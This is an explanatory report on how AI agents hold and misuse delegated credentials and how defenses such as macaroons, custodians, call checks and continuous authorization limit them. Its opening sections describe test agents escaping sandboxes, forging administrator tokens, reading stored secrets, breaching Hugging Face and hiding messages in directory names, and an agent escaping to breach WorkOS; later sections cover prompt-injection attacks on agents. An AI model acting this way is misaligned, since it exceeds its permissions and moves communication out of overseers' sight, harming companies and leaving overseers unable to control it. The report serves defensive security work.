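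Least privilege limited what some agents could do. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a production machine's temporary credentials, which allowed it to read information about that machine. When it requested wider listings and stored secrets, the system refused. In another case, an agent used a server account whose modest rights included reading a far more powerful credential, a secret belonging to the company's access management tool. With that secret, the agent could list everything in a cluster.

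Restrictions on network location worked less well. Hugging Face protected its code repositories by limiting which networks could reach them. The agents took a key to the company's private network and used it to enrol a machine they had already broken into elsewhere, so their requests came from inside it. An address restriction like the one that might have stopped the Drift logins gives little protection if a key is enough to join the trusted network, because an intruder only has to steal one more credential.

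On 13 July, the agents changed a private source repository and opened a draft pull request (a proposal to merge a change into the main code). The request was closed, and nothing was merged or released. If a change like that had gone into software that customers install automatically, it would have had the same effect as the release agent's poisoned package.

### Forged administrator tokens

That morning, agents exploited another flaw in OpenAI's Artifactory and copied the key it used to sign administrator tokens. They signed themselves a token and half an hour later were using it to list the service's users and permissions. At Hugging Face, an agent had already forged a token with stolen signing material and downloaded a private file from a user's account.

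The stolen Artifactory key still worked six days later. On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate test found the encrypted key, the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens, all left in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone could read. They made themselves a new administrator token. OpenAI notes that agents that can do this don't need to leave a program running on the machine they attack. Anyone searching for planted software, or using attestation to check the installed programs, could therefore have found nothing wrong while the agents kept their access.

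From there they reached OpenAI's store of secrets and read 956 of them, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. That tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. The responders connected the activity to Hugging Face the following day, a week after the intrusion there.

### Why revocation on 5 July didn't end the episode

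On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI cancelled a credential, rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the routes the agents had used to become administrators and stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads. The tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

The agents didn't need the old credential for this, because their sandboxes could still connect to Artifactory, which had other flaws. On 9 July, Artifactory issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. The repairs had some effect, because the agents' next attempts to become administrators failed, and they succeeded only when they stole the signing key on 13 July. OpenAI also couldn't revoke the tokens that Hugging Face's users had left online, since only Hugging Face or those users could do so.

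The agents' reasons for looking beyond the sandbox hadn't changed either. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks when the first board existed, and had rewarded some agents in training for work they did through improvised channels. Revoking a credential doesn't undo what a model has learned to do with one, and after the rebuild these agents put their messages into the names of directories instead of files.

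The responders also addressed only part of the problem. They found and repaired an administrator break-in, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board at the time or understand the significance of agents communicating.

### One credential for many agents

When many agents share a credential, the owner can't take it away from one of them. Suppose 500 workloads share one, and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of misusing it in a given month. The chance that at least one does is

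1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

If the owner revokes the credential whenever this happens, an average of 197 workloads lose access each month, almost all of them uncompromised. With separate credentials, the average would be half a workload. The disruption from revoking a shared credential gives an owner a reason to wait for more evidence, and waiting lengthens the exposure window.

Evidence is also harder to get. If a log records only the credential, responders can't tell from it which of the credential's holders used it. They can sometimes identify the culprit from other records, as OpenAI's responders did when they traced the June activity to ExploitGym.

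Distinct credentials helped show that OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating the same intrusion. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a stranger's account at another company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already detected the theft of two of those credentials and replaced them.

Giving each of these agents its own token wouldn't have been enough, because they passed credentials to one another. The log would show the agent that received the token from OpenAI, even if a different agent had used it. Proof of possession makes it harder to use another agent's token, but an agent that can read its private key can share that too. An agent that can't read its key can still use it to sign a request for another agent, though the log would then at least identify one of the agents involved.

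### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages. It then removed Artifactory from this research environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI's longer-term plan assumes that agents will sometimes take over a machine. High-risk code now has to run inside virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls, and can reach the internet only through a service that supplies cached pages for particular tasks. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to attack these defences regularly.

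OpenAI has also expanded a system in which software examines the agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate in hindsight. OpenAI did receive an early alert on 27 June, but staff let the test continue, so the rule to pause when in doubt may matter more than the faster alert.

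OpenAI removed the shared credential in July, but its plan doesn't list giving each agent its own credential with narrow permissions.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) blames ordinary bad design. Every agent could reach a shared component that had network access, though engineers have known for decades to expect sandboxes to fail. The history of the credentials largely supports this view. But the design might have lasted for years with conventional programs inside the sandboxes. These agents turned a package store into a means of communication and found several flaws that its developer didn't know about, so the same mistake did far more harm.

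The incident is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would behave like this. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work to measure the models' full abilities. It had also given the agents lighter instructions than its products use. In preliminary experiments afterwards, the standard instructions and software for its coding product cut the tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1 per cent of the earlier level. That could still leave a noticeable number of cases. If one unguarded run in 20 attacked something, a hundredfold reduction would leave five attacks in every 10,000 runs.

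### When the agent works for the thief

An agent's operator can also direct it to misuse credentials. ARTEX, an open-source program published on 26 July 2026, lets someone set a goal and have AI agents plan and carry out an attack. Its stated purpose was authorised security testing, but criminals and state-backed groups began using it within weeks.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. An application uses such a secret to prove its identity to an authorization server, so anyone who has the secret can act as the application inside an organisation's account. The agents used secrets in this way, then stole more keys. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) adds that, from 28 October, sign-ins to several organisations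 came from a single internet address and used application credentials that were still valid.

In these cases the compromised principal is the application whose secret leaked, and the agent uses that secret to steal data. The defences against theft still apply, but the owner has less time to use them. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*, reports one case in which an agent went from searching GitHub to stealing data in five minutes. The Drift intruder took four and a half days to get that far at Cloudflare. Five minutes is too short for a person to notice and decide what to do, so the owner would need to have the secret revoked automatically as soon as it appears in public, or to have given the application too little access for the theft to matter.

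Agents also let one group try many more targets. After a compromise at ConnectWise, whose backup service many IT companies use, a group Microsoft calls Storm-0940 tried to sign in to accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) links that campaign to the abuse of application credentials across Microsoft 365. People still direct much of this work. According to Zorz, a human operator steered the agents at key decisions in another campaign, which targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) likewise describes the tool as speeding up what the attackers already did.

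An attacker may be able to use an agent the victim already has. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes malicious updates to nx, a popular package for developers, which led to the theft of thousands of credentials. Once installed, the code checked whether the developer's machine had a command-line AI agent that could help it find secrets. Such an agent normally runs with its user's ambient authority. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported a weakness closer to the release agent's situation. Anthropic's Claude Code, running as an automated step in a GitHub repository, could expose the repository's secrets when it processed text from untrusted people. The researchers didn't report an actual theft.

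### The breaches at WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev

*AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) groups three intrusions at companies that serve software developers. The WorkOS intrusion is the only one with good evidence that an AI agent carried it out, and that agent wasn't working for an attacker.

WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* explains that a security researcher was testing the agent ARTEX when it escaped from its isolated environment. ARTEX found an internal sales tool that WorkOS had mistakenly left open to the internet. The agent got a valid credential for the tool by guessing it rather than stealing it, because the tool accepted a weak credential meant only for developers' own machines.

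The agent first got in on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October. An employee noticed heavy use of a connected system after the copying had finished. WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), included observations on AI-assisted attacks. Then the researcher came forward with request details and timestamps, which WorkOS and an outside firm matched to its logs. Without that information, WorkOS might not have traced the activity to the researcher.

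Northflank hosts other companies' applications and stores their environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include passwords and keys. On 30 October it told customers to assume that an intruder had decrypted all their variables. Its engineers had applied a first fix 19 minutes after an alert, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), but this couldn't cancel keys that other services had issued, so each customer had to revoke them at those services, as with Drift's API keys. Some customers reported that strangers were already using their keys to AI services.

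*Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026) announced on 1 November that an intruder at Trigger.dev had reached the environment variables of some customer organisations. Neither Trigger.dev nor Northflank attributed its breach to an AI agent. The clearest connection with AI at Northflank is what the thieves took. Axios's *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some attackers appear to run their AI tools on stolen business accounts and tokens, so a stolen AI key may help pay for another attack.

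These were part of a larger series. The security firm Wiz counted at least nine affected developer platforms in October, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Northflank*. One was probably Railway, another hosting company, where an intruder decrypted variables from up to 100,000 customer workspaces. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, write that six and a half hours passed between the first exploit and its discovery.

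These incidents can't be turned into a rate, because nobody has published how many agents held credentials over the same months and used them properly. The count of failures is also unreliable. A company may blame an AI agent for a person's work, or the reverse, and misuse that breaks nothing may never be recorded as an incident. An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board in late May, about two months before the public heard of it, and might have had no reason to publish anything if the agents had done nothing more than leave each other notes.

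## How can a delegated key be made safer for an AI agent to use?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face could pass credentials to one another because they held the credentials as text. The release agent needs some way to publish, so its company can't simply withhold the upload key. But the company can give the agent a token for a single release, tie the token to a second secret, or keep the key on another machine that uploads at the agent's request. It can also put a program between the agent and its tools to check every call. These defences differ mainly in what an attacker can still do after taking full control of the agent.

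### Tokens that can only be narrowed

An OAuth scope usually covers a whole kind of operation. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, contrasts permission to make transfers with permission to transfer $100 to Bob, which may be all a task needs. Only the authorization server can narrow an OAuth token, so an agent must go back to the server to give a helper less access than its own.

Any holder of a macaroon, a type of token that Birgisson and five co-authors introduced in 2014, can narrow what it permits without contacting anyone. Macaroons use HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code from the message, but nobody else can feasibly produce the code for a new message or work back from a code to the key.

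Suppose the registry has a secret key k and issues the company a macaroon with the identifier id and the code s₀, which together allow any operation on the company's packages. Before handing the macaroon to the release agent, the company adds four conditions, called caveats. The code from each step is the key for the next:

```
s₀ = HMAC(k, id)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "package = invoices")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = upload")
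s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "version = 4.2")
s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "time is before 18:00")
```

The agent receives id, the four caveats and s₄, but none of the earlier codes. When the agent uploads the package, the registry starts from k, repeats the calculation and compares its result with s₄. The registry then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

If the agent wants a helper to upload only the manual, it computes s₅ = HMAC(s₄, "file = manual.pdf") and passes on id, all five caveats and s₅. The helper can't remove the fifth caveat, because a macaroon with four caveats needs the code s₄, and getting s₄ from s₅ would mean recovering an HMAC key from its output. Editing an earlier caveat also fails, because every later code depends on it. Adding "version = 4.3" doesn't widen the helper's access, because the registry requires all the caveats to hold and no upload is both version 4.2 and version 4.3.

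A caveat restricts only those who receive the macaroon after the caveat is added. The release agent still has s₄, so it can ignore the limit it set for the helper, or send s₄ to the helper. The company therefore has to add its own caveats before it gives the agent the macaroon.

An attacker who controls the agent can now upload only one version of one package, and only before six o'clock. That is still enough to deliver a back door to every customer. The company could add a caveat containing the fingerprint of the build that its test service approved, so that the agent could upload only that file. This would stop the agent from swapping the build after approval, but not from uploading a back door that the test service had missed.

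### Checking a token without the secret

A server needs k to check a macaroon, but with k it can also create macaroons that have no caveats. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) therefore describes every verifier as a potential forger. This hardly matters when the registry is the only verifier, but it does when several companies have to check the same token.

Biscuit, a newer token format, uses public-key signatures instead. Each block of a Biscuit token contains a new public key, and the token carries the private key that matches the newest one. To narrow the token, a holder signs a new block with that private key and passes on only the new block's private key. Servers need only the issuer's public key to check the whole chain. The conditions are written in Datalog, a small logic language, so they can be more complex than a macaroon's.

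*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes Delegation Capability Tokens for AI agents. The tokens build on macaroons, an older design, so that authority narrows as one agent delegates to another. According to Prakash, this was a position paper without a protocol or any software to test.

Prakash's own Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) has a software implementation and uses Biscuit tokens for longer chains of delegation. The first block of each token sets the permitted operations, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates appends a signed block naming the recipient, the narrower permissions and the purpose. The last agent can add a block recording the result and its cost.

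The checks take little time. A Rust program verified a token for a single delegation in 0.049 milliseconds, and a Python program took 0.189. Each further delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token. In a system of several agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086 per cent of the total time. AIP also rejected all 600 attacks that Prakash tried, including attempts to exceed the permitted number of delegations.

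Those attacks targeted the tokens, but a misled agent doesn't need to attack its token, because it can already do anything the token permits. When it passes permissions to a hostile helper, it can write "prepare version 4.2" as the purpose.

### Tying a token to a key and to a chain

Macaroons and Biscuit tokens are bearer credentials unless a mechanism such as DPoP, which requires proof of possession, ties them to a holder's secret key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on lessons from its work on agent identity, recommends DPoP to protect against many kinds of token theft. But DPoP doesn't stop an attacker who controls the agent. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) classifies a DPoP token as "reusable authority" because its holder can use it to cause more than one operation.

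When one agent delegates to another, the company may also want the token to show who authorised whom. OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, records this. The requester sends the authorization server a subject token for the person whose authority is being used and an actor token for the agent that will act. The server returns a new token naming both, and later exchanges add more names.

Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, points to two weaknesses in the standard. It treats the list of earlier actors as information only, so it doesn't force permissions to narrow at each step. The list may also be false because of delegation chain splicing, a flaw disclosed to the OAuth working group in February 2026. Suppose the head of engineering has delegated to a documentation agent, and a support clerk has delegated to the release agent.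 A compromised intermediary with tokens from both delegations can submit the head of engineering's subject token with the release agent's actor token. The server may then sign a token recording a delegation from the head of engineering to the release agent that never happened.

Sweeney proposes a delegation server that keeps users' OAuth tokens in a vault. Agents receive short-lived delegation tokens, each tied to a DPoP key and to particular operations. Whenever an agent delegates, the server checks that the new token permits strictly less than its parent and signs a receipt linking the two. To use a service, the agent sends the server its delegation token and proof that it holds the key. The server then calls the service with the stored OAuth token and returns only the response. A compromised agent can still request every operation its delegation token covers, but it has no OAuth token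 to leak.

This proposal, dated 28 July 2026, is an individual Internet-Draft like Yakung's, not a standard. No working group has adopted it, and it expires on 29 January 2027 unless Sweeney renews it. Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on agent identity and delegation, and they disagree on basic points. One lets agents narrow tokens offline, as with macaroons, while Sweeney's draft requires contact with the server at every step so that revocation can take effect quickly. Another gives agents refresh tokens so that they can work while the user is away, while Sweeney's keeps those tokens in the vault. The OAuth working group added agents acting for users to its charter only in June 2026.

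### Keeping the key away from the agent

Sweeney's delegation server is a custodian, a trusted service that keeps a credential and carries out approved operations with it. OpenSSH's monitor does the same for a machine's private key. AI agents need this protection in practice because their add-on skills can leak credentials. Yu and colleagues cite an audit in which 520 of 17,022 skills did so.

In the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), which Yu and colleagues designed, a person approves a particular operation rather than giving the agent a key. For the release agent, an upload would go like this:

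1. The agent makes its usual upload request, with a reference where the key would normally be. The reference is useless at the registry.
2. The custodian converts the request into a standard description, which includes the package, the version and the file's fingerprint, and supplies a fresh random number.
3. An engineer reads the description on a trusted device and approves it with a passkey, a signing key that the device protects. The signature covers the description and the random number.
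4. The approval also gives the custodian a key that it needs to decrypt the stored upload key. The custodian uploads the file and returns the registry's response to the agent.

A thief who copies the custodian's database can't decrypt the upload key without an approval. The description the engineer approves must include everything that affects the operation. If it left out the build's fingerprint, the agent could show the engineer a clean build and then substitute another.

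On a test machine, a call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call with a key. Yu and colleagues simulated the passkey in software, so these figures exclude the time a person needs to read and approve a request. They leave open how much overhead approvals add under realistic workloads. An engineer can avoid repeated approvals by signing a standing grant for many operations, but the custodian then keeps the decryption key for as long as the grant lasts. Anyone who takes over the custodian while it is using a secret can read that secret.

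A compromised agent can propose any operation, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that SUDP will carry out even a dangerous one if someone approves an accurate description of it. The response to an operation can also contain credentials. For instance, if the custodian fetches the release agent's mail, it may return the recovery link for the upload key it is protecting.

MiniScope also keeps credentials with an intermediary and tries to work out which permissions a task needs. It arranges an application's permissions in a hierarchy, then calculates the minimal set that covers the agent's plan. *MiniScope* (Zhu, 2025) reports that the system slowed agents by 1 to 6 per cent and chose fewer permissions than a method that relied on a language model. But if a malicious bug report has already influenced the plan, the minimal set may include the permission the attacker wants.

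There may also be no single least set of permissions for a task. The release agent could publish by uploading a file, which needs access to the registry, or by committing a change that makes the build server upload one, which needs access to the repository. Neither set of permissions contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that MiniScope chooses between such sets by assigning weights to permissions, but does not discuss whether there is a unique best answer. Somebody has to set those weights by deciding how dangerous each permission is, and a wrong weight leads to a wrong choice.

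### Checking the values in each call

Many developers limit an agent only by choosing which tools it can see. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let a developer choose the tools. By default, none of them checked whether the particular values in a call were authorised before running it. ("Capability" here means access to a tool, not the unforgeable reference of an operating system.)

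In a demonstration, a compromised model issued a call to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain ran the call because the account number had the right format. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a program that checks values against lists the operator wrote in advance. ScopeGate blocked it because the attacker's account wasn't on the list. The list has to come from outside the model, since an injection that can change the call could otherwise change the list too.

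ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get round it. An attacking model that was given the reason for each refusal made 29 unauthorised attempts in 40 rounds, and none succeeded. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls. The prepared attempts had earlier exposed a mistake in the prototype, which let a payment through when the amount was "not a number", a special value that a simple check for amounts above the limit did not catch.

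This kind of check matters most for low-cost models. In the same work, 12 low-cost models attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3 per cent of trials on average, compared with 18.9 per cent for 15 flagship models.

Progent, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets operators write more flexible rules about tools and their arguments, and it can adjust those rules during a task. A solver determines whether a change would narrow or widen what the agent may do, and any change that widens it needs someone's approval. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) reports Progent's published results on two sets of simulated attacks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. Attacks succeeded in 1.0 per cent of cases on the first and 3.9 per cent on the second when a model wrote the rules, and none succeeded when people wrote them.

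*ToolFence* (2026) takes the values permitted in a tool call from the user's authenticated request. If a user asks an agent to put product P17 in a shopping basket, ToolFence allows one call to add P17. If planted text makes the agent propose P99 instead, the call fails.

A compromised agent under any of these checks can still make every call the rules allow. The rules work best for fields with few acceptable values, such as account numbers. The release agent's company can list the packages the agent may upload, but not every safe change to a build script or every safe email to a customer.

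### When every call is permitted

The main objection to checking calls one at a time is that a series of permitted calls can still do harm. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads confidential material and later sends a message outside the organisation. Each action may be part of its job, but together they leak the material. A program that judges each request separately has no record of the earlier reading when it decides whether to allow the message.

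The steps may also be spread across several agents. *AGENTCAP* (2026) gives each sub-agent only part of its parent's permissions, and messages between agents don't transfer any permissions. But if the recipient of a message does what the sender asks, the sender can still cause actions that its own permissions don't allow.

Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain, keeps a history of each session outside the model. The operator sorts tools into classes, such as reading and sending externally, and lists pairs of classes that may not occur in the same session. For example, once the agent has read a confidential file, the system refuses to send anything outside. Longer forbidden sequences catch indirect leaks, such as reading a file, copying its contents into another document and then sharing that document.

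Muruaga proves that the agent can't produce a listed harm by combining permitted actions. If a harm requires both actions in a forbidden pair, the agent must take one of them first. That action is already in the history when the agent proposes the other, so the system refuses the second. The proof assumes that the list includes at least one pair of actions that each harm requires, and that the system decides on one action at a time.

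For the main test, Muruaga treated the model as fully compromised. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, whether or not the model would have made that call itself. The test therefore doesn't rely on the model's resistance to attack, which is never complete. Muruaga cites a public contest in which all 13 leading models followed some injected instructions, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. The table also includes results from InjecAgent, another set of simulated attacks, where the attacker's call always succeeds if nothing blocks it.

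| Attack | Success without the checks | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75 to 100%, depending on the case | 0% |
| AgentDojo: deleting or destroying | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

The method mostly failed to stop the direct harms because each needed only one permitted action, so there was no forbidden combination to detect. The results also depend heavily on the list of forbidden combinations. Removing one pair raised the success rate for data theft in InjecAgent from zero to 39.9 per cent. On Agent Security Bench, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because the classification treated two tools for exporting data as tools for writing it.

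Writing a complete list of forbidden combinations is hard even for a modest set of tools. Muruaga sorted AgentDojo's 32 office tools into eight classes, which can form 28 pairs and, counting repeats, 512 ordered sequences of three. The final list forbade seven pairs and eight longer sequences. It didn't forbid reading followed by deleting, and four deletions got through. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, recommend that tests examine which unauthorised effects remain possible as well as what the agent did. By that standard, a zero in the table means only that the listed attacks failed.

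The checks also stopped some legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. Completion fell from 96.2 to 86.7 per cent for office tasks and from 68.8 to 58.8 per cent for banking tasks, but hardly changed for travel tasks. Progent, with rules written by people, performed about as well in the two areas where Muruaga compared the systems, and no attack succeeded against either one.

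The release agent may take the same steps in an attack as in a legitimate release. It reads a bug report, edits the code, builds the package and uploads it, whether the edit fixes a fault or adds a back door. Forbidding uploads after the agent has read text from strangers would stop the attack, but it would also stop most releases. Muruaga ran into a similar problem. Of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that got through, 14 used the same class of action as the user's own task.

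If the company has the agent read reports in one session and publish in another, an injected instruction can still carry over in a file. Muruaga tested an attack that read data in one session and sent it in the next. It succeeded because the history covers only one session.

### Following the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, tracks where information came from. One model sees only the user's request and writes a small program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values for the program to use. Each value carries a label naming its source, and an interpreter checks those labels before it runs a tool.

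Suppose an engineer asks the release agent to send the reporter of bug 812 a list of known workarounds. The planning model writes a program that looks up the reporter's address, finds the workarounds and sends them. If the bug report also contains a request for the server's configuration file, that request never reaches the planning model, so the program has no step for attaching the file. The second model could still return a false address, so the interpreter would need a rule restricting where such an email may go.

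The separation helps less when the untrusted text determines the work. If the engineer asks the agent to fix whatever the report describes, the plan must let the report influence the code. The new line in the build script is labeled as coming partly from a stranger, but so is every legitimate bug fix. The interpreter can refuse all changes with this label or send them to a person.

An attacker who controls only the second model can give the program false values but can't add steps. CaMeL doesn't protect against a planning model with an aim of its own, because that model writes the program. The interpreter still applies its rules about data to that program.

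### Budgets and human approval

A budget limits how much an agent can do with a permitted action. If the company lets the release agent read 20 customer records an hour, a compromised agent can read at most 4,320 in the nine days before anyone notices, instead of the whole database in a few minutes. But even a budget of one upload allows a poisoned release.

Several agents can also exceed a shared budget if they act at the same time. Suppose one upload remains, and the release agent and its helper both request it. If the checking program reads the remaining budget for both requests before recording either, it approves two uploads. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls the general problem stale authorization. ToolFence avoids it by reserving the budget before the call, so only one agent can use the last upload. This requires all checking programs to share one up-to-date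 record. If the record is unavailable, they have to stop the agents or risk exceeding the limit.

If the registry's reply gets lost, the agent doesn't know whether the upload worked and may retry by asking for permission again. CapLease, a system described in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), ties each budget to the user's original confirmation, so a repeated request returns the existing record instead of creating a second permission.

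Human approval can catch harmful actions that no rule anticipated, but people have limited attention. If the release agent makes 200 requests a day and each needs half a minute of review, an engineer spends 100 minutes a day on approvals. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people click "allow" by habit to keep the work moving. Attackers already exploit this by sending someone login requests until they accept one. An injected instruction could make an agent send repeated approval requests in the same way.

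Approving a plan once would take less time, and NIST mentions that model providers are working on such "flight plans", but the approval means less if the agent later has to change the plan. An engineer who approves "upload version 4.2" without looking at the changes also can't detect the back door any better than the registry can. The company could require approval only for uploads and emails with attachments, and have the engineer review the code changes each time. That would slow every release, but the engineer would probably read more carefully than someone answering 200 requests.

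### What the current rules require

Most of these designs are research prototypes. In practice, many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Booth and colleagues note that its authorization rules follow the draft of OAuth 2.1. A protected MCP server uses OAuth with PKCE, which checks that the program collecting a token is the one that started the request. The rules recommend that an agent begin with minimal scopes and ask for more when it needs them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* reports that servers must also recognise that a broad scope can include narrower ones.

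MCP covers the connection between one program and one server. Prakash points out that its tokens don't record the chain of delegations and that an agent can't narrow a token's permissions itself. Authorization is also optional in MCP. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic that found no authentication on any of the roughly 2,000 MCP servers it examined. The first improvement for those servers would be to require any credential at all.

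MCP's elicitation feature also lets a server request more information from the user during a task. Under the protocol, servers should not use it to request sensitive information, because a user who enters a password this way gives the agent the means to impersonate them.

NIST's project on agent identity is still at the planning stage. In the February concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to give an agent least privilege when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. They also ask how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, how to link that action to the person who approved it, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. Software development and deployment is one of three possible examples for the project, so a demonstration could resemble the release agent. The paper leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

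The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on 10 November. The NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, offers a summary of the comments and a collection of resources on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.) The centre is still accepting comments and has not yet drafted a project description. Once it has, it plans to build example systems in its laboratory and publish a guide to them.

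## When should an agent's conduct change its permissions?

The company sets the release agent's token limits and tool rules before a run starts, when nobody knows how it will go. Under continuous authorization, software recomputes an agent's permissions during the run as evidence about the agent changes. For example, the release agent might lose permission to upload when a monitor detects it following instructions from a bug report, and regain it after an engineer investigates.

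### Zero trust

Older company networks checked people at the edge and then let them reach most of what was inside. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (August 2020) compares this to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint counts as trusted. Under zero trust, a company assumes that an attacker is already inside. A policy decision point decides whether to allow each request, and a policy enforcement point close to the resource lets it through or blocks it. The company grants access one session at a time, and the decision can depend on the requesting machine's current state.

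Despite the name, the checks need not be continuous, since NIST accepts an evaluation made "sometime recently". They also differ in how much history they use. According to SecurityWeek, a "singular" algorithm evaluates each request by itself, which is fast but can miss an attack that stays within the user's role. A "contextual" algorithm also considers recent requests, so it is more likely to detect a subverted credential if the pattern of requests is unusual.

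In NIST's draft guide *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), the inputs to access decisions include the consistency of a user's behaviour, and risk assessment continues after a session has opened. Consistency is probably a weaker signal for an AI agent than for an accountant. The release agent's work depends on the latest bug report, so a legitimate run may look nothing like the previous one.

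### Authority that rests on evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties each permission to the evidence that justified it. It distinguishes evidence that is invalid, such as an expired test report, from evidence that is valid but no longer applies, such as a report on a trading agent tested in calm markets that have since become volatile. In either case, the claim based on that evidence loses its support, and the owner's policy determines how much authority to remove. The agent's authority never exceeds a ceiling the owner set in advance.

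Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading program. The owner capped each order at $30,000, and the policy initially let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. The test then switched the market from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one without changing the agent. The system cut the limit to $1,000 and withdrew live trading, so the agent could only propose simulated orders for approval. The system restored the agent's earlier authority when the market returned to its earlier state.

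Given the same facts, a more tolerant policy let live trading continue with a $5,000 limit. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk to accept before the evidence can determine the permissions.

The system also numbers each state of the agent's authority, much as EROS numbers its objects. In one test, the system approved an order under the first number and then reduced the agent's authority. The gateway refused the order before it reached the broker.

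Shajari reports 48 tests of the trading rules. The broker was simulated, and the test software notified the system of each change directly. The tests show that the program follows its rules once it is notified of a change, but not that a monitor would detect a misled agent. Shajari leaves detectors of bad behaviour to others. For the release agent, detection is the harder part, because a prompt injection is less obvious than a market crash.

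### Carrying an alarm along a chain

An agent can also be sound while working for a compromised one. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) describes a way to pass a security event along a chain of delegations. Suppose the release agent has delegated to the log reader, which has delegated to the summariser, and a monitor reports that the release agent is compromised. The summariser's credential is still valid. *Agent-ZTA* distinguishes the most the delegation allows, D, from what the summariser may do at the moment, E, and always keeps E within D. The policy might remove the right to write from E but leave the right to read.

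An event can also affect agents higher up the chain. If the summariser reads a malicious log entry, the system reassesses the log reader's and release agent's requests that depend on the same piece of work. It can put that branch into a restricted mode or into "jail", which allows few or no operations. The delegation itself remains in force, so an owner can restore the agents' rights without issuing new credentials.

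Other branches keep running because the system judges each request by the delegation path it relies on. The log reader can therefore keep working for the support agent, but this assumes that the problem stays in one branch. If the log reader has saved the malicious entry in its memory, it may follow the same instruction when it next works for the support agent. The policy would then need to treat the log reader as suspect on both paths.

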